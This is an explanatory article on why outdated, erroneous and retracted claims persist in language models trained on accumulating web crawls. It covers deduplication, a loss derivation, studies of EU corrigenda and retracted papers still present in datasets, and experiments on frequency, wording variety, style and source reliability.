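# How outdated and discredited claims persist in language models trained on accumulating web data

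## How does an outdated claim get from the web into one model after another?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a huge body of existing text, its training corpus, most of which comes from public web pages. A page that lists a former prime minister as still in office, repeats a newspaper's mistake or describes a study that a journal has since withdrawn usually stays online alongside newer pages with the current version, and the people who build training corpora collect both. A correction is any text that replaces or withdraws an earlier claim, from a one-line erratum to a rewritten page. A model has a stale association when it still favours the earlier claim after such a correction.

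### Four ways for a claim to go out of date

Some outdated claims leave a dated notice behind that a developer could look up. Others leave nothing of the kind.

| Case | Example | Is there a dated correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | A country gets a new prime minister | The change has a date, but old pages rarely carry a notice, because they were right when their authors wrote them |
| Corrected error | A newspaper prints the wrong death toll | Often, as an erratum or corrigendum; sometimes an editor just alters the page |
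| Retracted finding | Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010 | Yes, a retraction notice from the journal |
| Abandoned attitude | Editorials against votes for women | No. The laws changed on known dates, but nobody withdrew the editorials |

A retraction notice covers only the retracted paper. The news stories, blog posts and later articles that repeated the finding are on sites with other owners, and most never get a notice. Attitudes are even harder to flag, since they are spread across thousands of texts that may never state them outright. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) divides the conflicts in web text into similar categories (time-sensitive, incorrect and subjective content) and adds a fourth, unsettled scientific questions.

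### From web page to training corpus

Most language model developers start from Common Crawl instead of collecting web pages themselves. This foundation has gathered pages since 2007 with a crawler, a program that fetches them automatically, and gives them away in dated snapshots. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) describes Common Crawl as the basis of most open and commercial pretraining datasets. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About 0.7 billion of their addresses were new to the crawler, so it had visited roughly two thirds of them before.

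Crawlers revisit some sites more than others. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano model a crawl as a draw from an urn of web addresses. In each round the crawler catches some addresses, others vanish, and new ones replace them. When every address was equally likely to be caught, the model did not fit Common Crawl's records for 2020 to 2025, so they had to add a persistent core of well-linked sites that every crawl catches. This core takes up a larger share of each snapshot than of the web. For example, if the core made up a fifth of all addresses and a crawl caught half of the rest, the core would fill a third of the snapshot.

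Many web pages stay the same from one crawl to the next. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that Common Crawl revisited addresses across snapshots with no change in their content. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German academic sites from 2012 to 2025 and found only 111 million distinct texts among the 786 million web texts extracted. Of the distinct texts, 32% appeared in at least two crawls. The figure for PDF files was 58%, which matters for retracted findings because research papers often circulate as PDFs.

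Developers then filter the raw pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to December 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. They removed spam and adult sites, texts of extreme length, texts full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. These tests all concern a document's form and language, so a well-written page with a superseded claim passes them easily.

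The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated text. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of every document and deletes those whose fingerprints match. Fuzzy deduplication also looks for near-copies. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) cut each document into overlapping five-word strings, computed 112 fingerprints from them, and set the procedure to catch documents at least 75% similar.

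A corrected page often differs from its older version by a sentence or two, so fuzzy deduplication can treat them as duplicates and delete either one. Penedo and colleagues kept a random document from each group of duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues kept the one with the latest crawl date, which helps, but an unrevised mirror crawled in 2024 would still be kept over a corrected original crawled in 2023. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) by default does not deduplicate across months, partly because doing so might remove pages where only a few key facts had been updated.

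How often an unchanged page counts also depends on how widely a developer deduplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and the models they trained on the remainder hardly improved. In one 2013 snapshot, the text that survived contained more advertising and keyword lists than the text they had deleted. So they deduplicated each snapshot separately instead, which means a page that stays unchanged through ten snapshots can appear ten times. For example, the English part of *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles deduplicated the same way, shrinks from 79 million articles to 21 million when each web address is counted only once.

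Ettinger and colleagues did deduplicate across snapshots, but they then scored every page for quality and trained the model on the best ones up to seven times.

### The stages of training, and two kinds of repetition

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus. Olmo 3 was pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion for a more recent model, including Common Crawl pages up to October 2025.

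Midtraining comes next and uses a smaller, more selective body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) places it between pretraining and post-training in both timing and amount of data, and lists code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text as typical material. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes reasoning and the handling of long documents among its aims. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used in its pretraining. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

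Models acquire most of their factual knowledge during pretraining, as Ye and colleagues point out, and the parts of a pretraining corpus can differ in age. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. If a model learned about a subject mainly from Wikipedia, its effective cutoff for that subject (the date up to which its knowledge is current) may be well before the date of the newest page in the corpus.

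"Retraining" usually means that a developer trains a new model from scratch on a larger corpus. Li and colleagues describe training jointly on many or all past snapshots as the typical practice. Developers normally shuffle the text, so all years are mixed. The new model takes nothing from the old one, but it is trained on the same old pages because they are still in the corpus.

The alternative is to continue training an existing model on new text. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, already contain the outdated association, and the new text has to override it. Developers commonly mix in older text as well, because a model trained only on new pages loses much of what it learned from earlier ones. This practice, known as replay, helps preserve outdated claims along with useful knowledge.

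### Why next-token training keeps both versions

At each step of pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

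Ye and colleagues use the British prime minister as their example. Web pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson, and pages from late 2022 name Rishi Sunak. Training on each page makes the model more likely to give the name on that page, and no step in training chooses between the two names.

It is possible to say exactly where this tug-of-war ends. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives a short derivation. Take *N* passages that lead up to the same claim in the same words, and let a share *y* of them continue with the stale version and the rest, 1 − *y*, with the current one. Call the probability that the model gives to the stale version *x*. The total loss is

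−*N y* ln *x* − *N* (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *x*).

The slope of the loss with respect to *x* is −*N y*/*x* + *N* (1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*), which is zero only when *x* = *y*. The loss rises on either side, so that point is the minimum. The model therefore does best when the probability it gives to the stale version equals that version's share of the text. The formula has no term for truth or date. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the general case: for any number of contexts and answers, the best prediction gives each answer a probability equal to the frequency with which it followed that context.

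Suppose 60% of the text gives the stale version of a claim. A model that assigns that version a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 per passage. A better-informed model that assigns it only 10% has an average loss of 1.42, so training would push it towards 60%.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor an answer in proportion to its share of the training text by training them from scratch on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and made up half the text, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights assigned the right answer 49% to 51% of the probability. When false solutions outnumbered true ones by 60 to 40, a smaller model ranked the false answer higher in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. The match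 was not exact, since models favored errors without any pattern slightly less than their share of the text would predict, and the same was true of one consistent rule that altered only a single step. Outdated claims, however, are usually consistent. For example, the pages that still name a former prime minister as the current one all name the same person.

Evidence from ordinary text is less precise. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the verb tense that two OLMo 2 models associate with a given year with counts from their training data. The models were closer to the counts than to a random baseline. For facts that change over time, *DYNAMICQA* (2024) starts from the expectation that a model will spread its probability over several competing answers.

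### An illustration with 1,000 pages

In a hypothetical example, a corpus has 1,000 pages on some claim, 600 of them outdated. Each new crawl adds 500 pages. Most of the people who wrote them know the current version, but a tenth still repeat the old one. After every crawl, a developer trains a new model from scratch on everything collected so far.

| Crawls added | Pages in total | Stale pages | Stale share |
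|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 650 | 43% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 700 | 35% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 750 | 30% |

The share of stale pages falls while their number rises. After *n* crawls the share is 10% plus 1/(*n* + 2), so it falls quickly at first and then slowly. It takes eight crawls to reach 20%, and it never falls below 10%, because 10% of the new pages are stale.

Which version a user sees depends on how the model selects an answer from its probabilities. A model that always gives its most probable answer switches to the current version after one crawl, when the stale share drops below half. A model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would still give the old version three times in ten after the third crawl.

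### Where real training departs from the rule

The illustration counts each page once. Suppose instead that every page stays online unchanged, that every crawl fetches all of them again, and that the developer deduplicates only within each snapshot, as Penedo and colleagues did. By the third crawl, the original thousand pages count four times each and the newest 500 only once. The stale share then falls to 50%, 43% and 39% over the three crawls, taking twice as many crawls to reach a given level as before. Quality scores can shift the balance in either direction, since a page that counts seven times may be an excellent account of either the current view or the old one. The assumption that a tenth of new pages are stale is also a guess, and that share could grow if models write some of those pages from their own stale associations.

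The derivation also assumes that nothing in the context distinguishes the versions, but real pages contain clues, such as a date in the headline or the site's name. If nine in ten of the pages that mention 2026 give the current version, a model that has learned to use the date should give that version 90% of the time when a prompt mentions 2026, regardless of its share in the whole corpus. Without a date in the prompt, the model's answers are closer to the overall mix. Ye and colleagues note that pretraining typically ignores where and when a text originated, so the model has only the clues in the text itself.

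Another assumption is that training reaches the minimum, but Pietsch concedes that it may not. A model with limited capacity that sees the data only once or twice may never learn either version of a rare claim. Real pages also word the same claim in many ways, so the model has to generalise across them. Features other than frequency, such as how well a version fits with the rest of the text, can also affect the result.

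Finally, the formula doesn't account for the order of the training text. This is a fair approximation for shuffled pretraining, but less so once developers add new text at the end or choose a small set of pages for midtraining. Post-training can then change which version of a claim the assistant gives in conversation, while the other version keeps much of its probability in the base model.

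## How much corrected material is still in training data in its original form?

How readily a model repeats an outdated claim depends largely on that claim's share of the training text. For most claims, nobody knows the share, because there is no list of everything on the web that has gone out of date. Official corrections are easier to study because the publisher gives both the wrong and the right wording, or at least names the faulty paper, so a researcher can search a corpus for the original.

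Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for the original versions of material subject to three kinds of correction. The European Union issues corrigenda, notices that replace a passage in an act it has already published. The RFC Editor, which publishes the technical documents behind Internet standards (RFCs), lists reported errors and marks some as verified. The Retraction Watch database lists retracted research papers.

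| Dataset | What Gracia searched for | Found in original form |
|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources (EU legal acts) | 2,082 corrected passages | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (French and Italian web pages) | 1,764 corrected passages from EU acts | At least 124 (7.0%) |
| A sample of FineWeb (English web pages) | 2,321 verified RFC errata | 60 (2.6%) |
| peS2o (research papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 (32%) |

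The percentages measure different things. EurlexResources contains the acts themselves, so the search checked which wording each act has. In the web datasets, it checked only whether any page repeats the faulty passage. Few sites quote any given passage of EU law, so the 7% doesn't mean that the other 93% appear there in corrected form.

### EU law

Gracia started from corrigenda that correct a single language version (French, Italian or English). They contained 3,847 corrections to acts published by the end of 2021, and EurlexResources included the relevant act for 2,960 of these corrections. Searching could distinguish the faulty wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 of the 2,960, and the faulty wording was still present for 1,989 of those.

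The search failed its first accuracy check, getting only 24 of 30 sampled cases right. Gracia then changed the matching rule, and the search got all 30 right on a new sample, but the 95.5% figure therefore depends on a rule that Gracia chose after seeing some of the results. The figure is still plausible, because the dataset holds the acts as first published. Gracia checked 337,204 of its documents and found no corrigenda. The EU's legal website also offers consolidated versions that include the corrections, so the dataset's builders could have avoided many of these errors by using those.

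Many of the errors are minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the provision. Excluding changes of scope, which are the most debatable, leaves 20. For example, the French version of a 2002 directive on working time in road transport sets the minimum period for keeping records at one year instead of the correct two.

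To find copies on the wider web, Gracia searched 599 million French and Italian pages in FineWeb-2. Gracia tried to estimate how common such copies are, but the estimate failed its check twice, so Gracia counted confirmed cases instead. For each correction with possible matches, an AI model read up to five pages, stopping if it found the faulty passage. It confirmed 124 cases, which a further check reduced to about 116. Of the 124, 113 were on sites not run by the EU. The rate of confirmed cases was 11.0% for Italian and 2.4% for French.

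### Internet standards and retracted papers

For the RFC errata, Gracia counted only pages that Common Crawl had fetched more than a month after someone reported the error. The 60 errors were on 20 sites. One error, from RFC 1534, gives the number of an option in DHCP, the protocol that assigns network addresses to devices, as 51 instead of 53. For 58 of the 60 errors, no page in the sample fetched after the report had the corrected wording.

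If this count used the date of each erratum's last update instead of its first report, only 2 of the 60 would remain, mostly because a 2019 migration changed the update dates of many old errata. The sample was about 1/150 of FineWeb, so the full dataset probably contains more such cases.

Gracia searched the corpus for retracted papers by title and year and estimated that it contained 12,200 of them, after allowing for false matches. The matching failed its first check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but in a larger sample 145 of 150 were correct. In health and biology, the corpus contained nearly half of the retracted papers that Gracia searched for. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, the corpus had no mention of the retraction.

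Retracted papers aren't always wrong. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised result may still be correct, so peS2o contains fewer discredited findings than retracted papers.

### How far to trust these counts

Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, read and classified the material for the study. Other sessions of the same model checked the work, so a mistake that Claude makes consistently could pass unnoticed. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review which errors were serious, but used two other AI systems instead, and they saw Claude's classifications before making their own judgments. The only human reviewer was a law student, who checked the legal examples and a few other items. The limited independent review affects the counts of serious errors and web copies more than the 95.5%, which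 comes from a text search that anyone can rerun.

Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, a company that develops the measurement instrument used in the study and has filed patent applications. Gracia therefore has a commercial interest in such errors looking common. But Gracia wrote down the methods and predictions for each step in advance, published the data and reported the failures, including six checks. One incorrect prediction was that at least 20% of the EU errors would be found on the web.

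The study doesn't show that models learn the original wording from these datasets. When Gracia asked five chat models about corrected passages, they often gave the original wording, but they could have learned it elsewhere or guessed. To test the link, Gracia compared two masked language models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. One was a base model, and the other was the same model after extra training on MultiLegalPile, a legal collection that includes EurlexResources.

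Gracia scored 1,602 pairs of original and corrected passages with both models. If the legal model had learned the errors from the legal texts, the original wording should have scored better more often with it than with the base model, and Gracia predicted a gap of at least 5 percentage points. The original scored better in 53.0% of pairs with the legal model and 54.6% with the base model, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the base model was trained on Common Crawl text that may already have included the same acts.

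### Why corrections do not displace the originals

A correction is often published separately from the original, so a dataset can easily include one without the other. An EU corrigendum leaves the original publication unchanged, and a journal's retraction notice has its own page. Journals also keep retracted papers online on purpose. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends keeping these papers accessible and clearly labelled. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* looked at 120 retracted papers and found the full text of 115, but only 98 had a clear label on at least one public version.

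Copies on other sites are harder to label, because the journal doesn't control them. Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, examined 46 retracted articles on Covid-19. They found original versions of 27 still online and not marked as retracted, 15 in full and 12 as abstracts, mainly on preprint servers and the academic networking site ResearchGate. One article, which claimed a link between Covid-19 and 5G phone networks, was available in full on at least 60 websites.

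New papers also keep citing retracted ones, which adds new text that repeats the old claim. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 238 of 792 retracted articles with citations were cited more after retraction than before. Citing papers acknowledge the retraction more often in famous cases. According to an earlier count that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 72% of the citations of Wakefield's MMR paper from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged its retraction.

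A finding can also spread without a citation to the original paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper. After the retraction, 35 articles described its methods or results. Of 161 citations of those articles, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. A developer who searched a corpus for the retracted paper's title would miss those 23.

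Copies also bring old versions of web pages into new crawls. Cheng, Marone and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dated Data* (2024) with about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles. They collected monthly versions of each article from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured several models' perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is lowest for the version that best matches what the model learned. Cheng and colleagues took the month with the lowest perplexity as each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

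The training data for RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a copy of Wikipedia from March of that year, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for texts that closely resembled any version of the articles, and dated each text by its nearest match. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and most of these came from Common Crawl. A crawl from 2023 contained many versions of articles dating back to 2016.

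The RefinedWeb dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of its pages from other sites, and a model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff of around January 2020, three years before the dataset's last crawl. Models trained on the Pile, an older dataset, had an effective cutoff that matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, because the Pile's developers had included that copy three times. Models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff. All these models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from the exact dates, but Common Crawl still contains copied pages.

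### What deduplication misses

Whether deduplication removes an old version depends on how much the page has changed. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, divide each document's 112 fingerprints into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. Let *s* be the number of five-word strings that two documents share, divided by the number of different strings in the two together. Each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, so the procedure catches the pair with probability

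1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

Correcting one word on a 1,000-word page alters five of its 996 five-word strings, which gives an *s* of 99%. If the old and new versions are in the same snapshot, the procedure will almost certainly treat them as duplicates, and FineWeb then keeps one at random. If an editor instead changes 60 words scattered through the page, *s* falls to 54% and the procedure has only a 9% chance of identifying the two versions as duplicates. Both then usually stay in, unless an intermediate version is similar enough to both to link them.

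A simpler method can miss duplicates that have even trivial differences. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4, another web dataset, that differed only in spaces and line breaks, although C4's developers had tried to remove repeated three-sentence passages.

Newer deduplication procedures can also leave old copies in the data. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus made from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and several curated collections. Among near-copies, its developers prefer curated documents to web pages and newer documents to older ones. If the first preference takes priority, they keep an old curated copy instead of a newer web page. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues divided the 12.7 billion documents left after exact deduplication into 32 parts and looked for near-copies only within each part. If they divided the documents at random, any two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing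 in the same part.

Developers may also restore some of the repetition after removing near-copies. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes keeping one document from each group of near-copies, recording how many there were, and using that number to decide which documents to repeat in training. A widely copied page can therefore regain influence even if it is outdated.

Program code provides an independent check on how often old versions survive, because programmers usually record every revision of a file. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared the Stack v2, a public training dataset with 583 million code files, with an archive of these records. They estimate that 17% of the files had a newer version, and that about 17% of those had an update that fixed a bug. In a smaller, deduplicated edition, 10% of files had a newer version. That edition included files affected by 6,947 publicly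 catalogued security flaws that already had a fix.

Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the dataset's release in 2024. Jahanshahi and Mockus identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, and 3 of the 20 they checked by hand weren't clearly fixes. They didn't test whether models trained on the files reproduce the bugs. But their method doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement, and their results are broadly consistent with Gracia's counts.

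### How a scanning error reached the models

People rarely trace a single error from its source into a language model. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is easier to trace than most because the phrase has no real meaning. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. In one, from 1959, "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. When someone digitised the articles, the software read straight across from one column to the other.

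The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" next appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues think this was a separate error, a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a standard laboratory technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

Retraction Watch (2025) reported that nearly two dozen papers contained the phrase by early 2025. A chemist had flagged one of them in November 2022, and its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it in 2024 over several concerns, including its peer review. The publisher MDPI corrected the wording in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

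Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them fragments of the 1950s articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers then compared what they knew of each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

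That conclusion is an inference from the timing and the published lists of datasets. The prompts also came from the articles that the software had misread, so the test shows that the models reproduce the scanning error in that context, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would use the phrase elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether models then passed the phrase on to scientists. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, suggested that an AI model had picked it up from the 1959 article and that authors had copied it from the model's text. GPT-3 can't be the source of the phrase in the 2017 and 2019 papers, which predate it. It could have contributed to the increase in the 2020s, but so could further translation errors or authors copying from one another.

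A developer could easily filter out every page that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

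## When two versions conflict, what decides which one a model learns?

A version's share of the training text predicts how strongly a model will favour it only if the versions differ in no other way. On the web, one version may appear mainly in newspapers and the other in forum posts, and a model may already favour one of them before a developer updates it with new text. Researchers study these influences by training models on conflicting versions of made-up facts. The main possible influences are how often each version appears, how varied its wording is, the style and apparent source of its text, its agreement with the rest of the corpus, and what the model has already learned.

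### How often each version appears

In Krestnikov's experiments, models usually favored the more common solution when the wrong solutions all followed one rule. Krestnikov also tested wrong solutions that disagreed with one another, giving a model with 86 million weights one right solution to each problem and one, two or four different wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right solution 50%, 33% and 20% of the probability, but this model gave it 56%, 45% and 36%.

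Disagreement among the wrong versions also affects which answer a model ranks highest. When half the training text followed a single false rule, a very small model ranked the right solution above the wrong one in 47% of comparisons. When that half was split at random between two false rules, the figure rose to 79%. The right solutions had about 48% of the total probability in both cases, so the second false rule mostly just split the wrong solutions' share.

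This can also work against a correction. Suppose a newspaper reports 40 deaths in a flood, and later reports raise the toll to 52, then 57, then 61. If 40% of the text gives the first figure and 20% gives each later one, most of the text contradicts the first figure. But 40 is still the most common answer, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would give 40.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured what happens at more extreme ratios. They trained models from scratch on pairs of associations that shared most of their words, with one association 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The two were compatible, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", so an attentive reader could learn both. The researchers then measured how often a model gave the common ending where the rare one belonged, relative to how well it had learned the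 common one. This error rate, *R*, followed the formula

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀),

where *P* is the ratio of the two frequencies and α and *P*₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

Errors were also more frequent in larger models and when the phrase that distinguished the two associations was short compared with the words they shared. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one trained model answered "Kim Jong Un", as if the word "singer" were missing. A year is also a short phrase, so a model may give the old name even when the prompt states the year. For example, "The prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2026 is" differs from its 2020 counterpart by a single number. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test dates this way.

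In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied frequency in models that were already trained. They invented 50 pairs of people, with four facts true of both people in each pair. They then trained the last few layers of three models on these facts, showing one fact more often for one person and another more often for the other. They measured how strongly each fact biased the model towards the person it had appeared with more often, as a difference in log-probability per token. The bias grew with the imbalance in all three models, but by very different amounts. From the lowest imbalance to the highest, it rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. Because the facts were true of both people, the results show that frequency can bias a model's choice even when no text contains an error.

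### How varied the wordings are

A model learns more from different wordings of a statement than from the same number of identical copies. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. To test whether this also applies to more complicated material, Lee and colleagues collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that OLMo 2 had not seen in training. Other language models then paraphrased each document and retold its content as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

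The researchers trained OLMo 2 on different combinations of these texts, always with the same number of tokens about each subject. The table gives multiple-choice scores for the version with 7 billion weights, in conditions close to its original pretraining.

| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
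| The document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The document, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model answered the questions best when it had read only retellings, even though the questions about stated facts came from sentences in the original. A model that had read the original repeatedly was better at completing those sentences word for word. The benefit of retellings was slight in the smallest model, which had 1 billion weights, and grew with model size.

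*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar difference. Models trained only on one repeated sentence could often give an approximately correct answer, but they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking. Training on restatements and questions gave better results on tasks that required applying the fact or combining it with another. A few paraphrases may be enough, since in *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) their benefit began to level off at about three per fact.

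None of these three experiments gave a model two conflicting versions. A model would probably learn a version with many retellings rather than one with a single wording, but this is an inference from how well models learn each kind of text separately.

### Newspaper style against novel style

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment on conflicting text in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study and an employer. They then created a second biography under each name, with all five details changed. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 50 templates in each of several styles, and filled five randomly chosen templates with each set of details.

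To compare newspapers with novels, for example, they put one version of a biography into five newspaper-style texts and the conflicting version into five novel-style texts. Each version therefore appeared equally often and in the same number of wordings. Because the people were fictional, the model had no prior knowledge of them.

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on these texts for five passes. They then tested it with pairs of short sentences, such as two that gave different birthplaces for the same person, and checked which sentence it considered more probable. Their preference score is the share of pairs in which the version in style A won:

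Pr(A, B) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*p*(*s*_A) > *p*(*s*_B)].

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *p*(*s*_A) and *p*(*s*_B) are the probabilities of the two sentences, and the bracket is 1 if *p*(*s*_A) > *p*(*s*_B) and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means the model has no preference.

| Style A | Style B | Pr(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
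| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

Newspaper style beat novel style in 80.1% of pairs about birth dates but only 55.0% of pairs about employers. Newspapers still scored 64.8% when Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, which suggests that the sentences' resemblance to newspaper prose does not fully explain the preference. Newspaper style also beat social media style in three other models, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, with scores of 57.2% to 77.3%. Within one family of models, the preference grew with model size.

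These advantages are modest, since even the novels won more than a third of their pairs against newspapers. In Krestnikov's experiments, a 60 to 40 majority won 72% of comparisons. The set-ups are too different to compare exactly, but this suggests that a formal style has less effect than a moderate majority.

Later work has found a similar preference when the conflicting text is in a model's prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but simply repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so this result supports the training experiments only by analogy.

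### Agreement with the rest of the corpus

Li and colleagues suggested that models favour newspapers because newspaper articles agree with other training text more often than novels do. To test this, they invented sources with no reputation. Each text began with "According to" and the name of a fictional newspaper from group A or group B, and the two groups gave conflicting details about the same people. For some of these people, the researchers added texts in a neutral style, most of which agreed with group A. For the rest, the training data contained only one text from each group.

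When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. As the balance shifted towards group A, it increasingly favoured group A's version, even for people it had read about only in the two conflicting texts. It had learned which newspapers were usually consistent with the other texts. Learning this took repeated exposure, and the preference score levelled off only at the tenth pass through the data.

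The method also worked with a less obvious clue in one test, where every text cited the same newspaper and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. A model could therefore, in principle, learn that later issues of a publication are more reliable. It could equally learn the opposite if most pages in its corpus still agree with the older issues.

Li and colleagues also used supporting texts to change the original preference for newspapers. When the supporting texts were evenly balanced, the preference disappeared, and when nine in ten agreed with the novels, it reversed. These results come from further training on synthetic biographies. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test in pretraining, so their account of where the original preference came from is still a hypothesis.

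An earlier experiment had shown that models can learn to rely on a source and then extend that reliance to new claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. In the first stage of training, the model read questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions of who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the first tag might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answers would say that "xyz" had been a queen.

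In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases but no questions, so nothing in this stage showed which definitions were right. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up across 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed it to do so. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the unreliable ones less when it answered questions.

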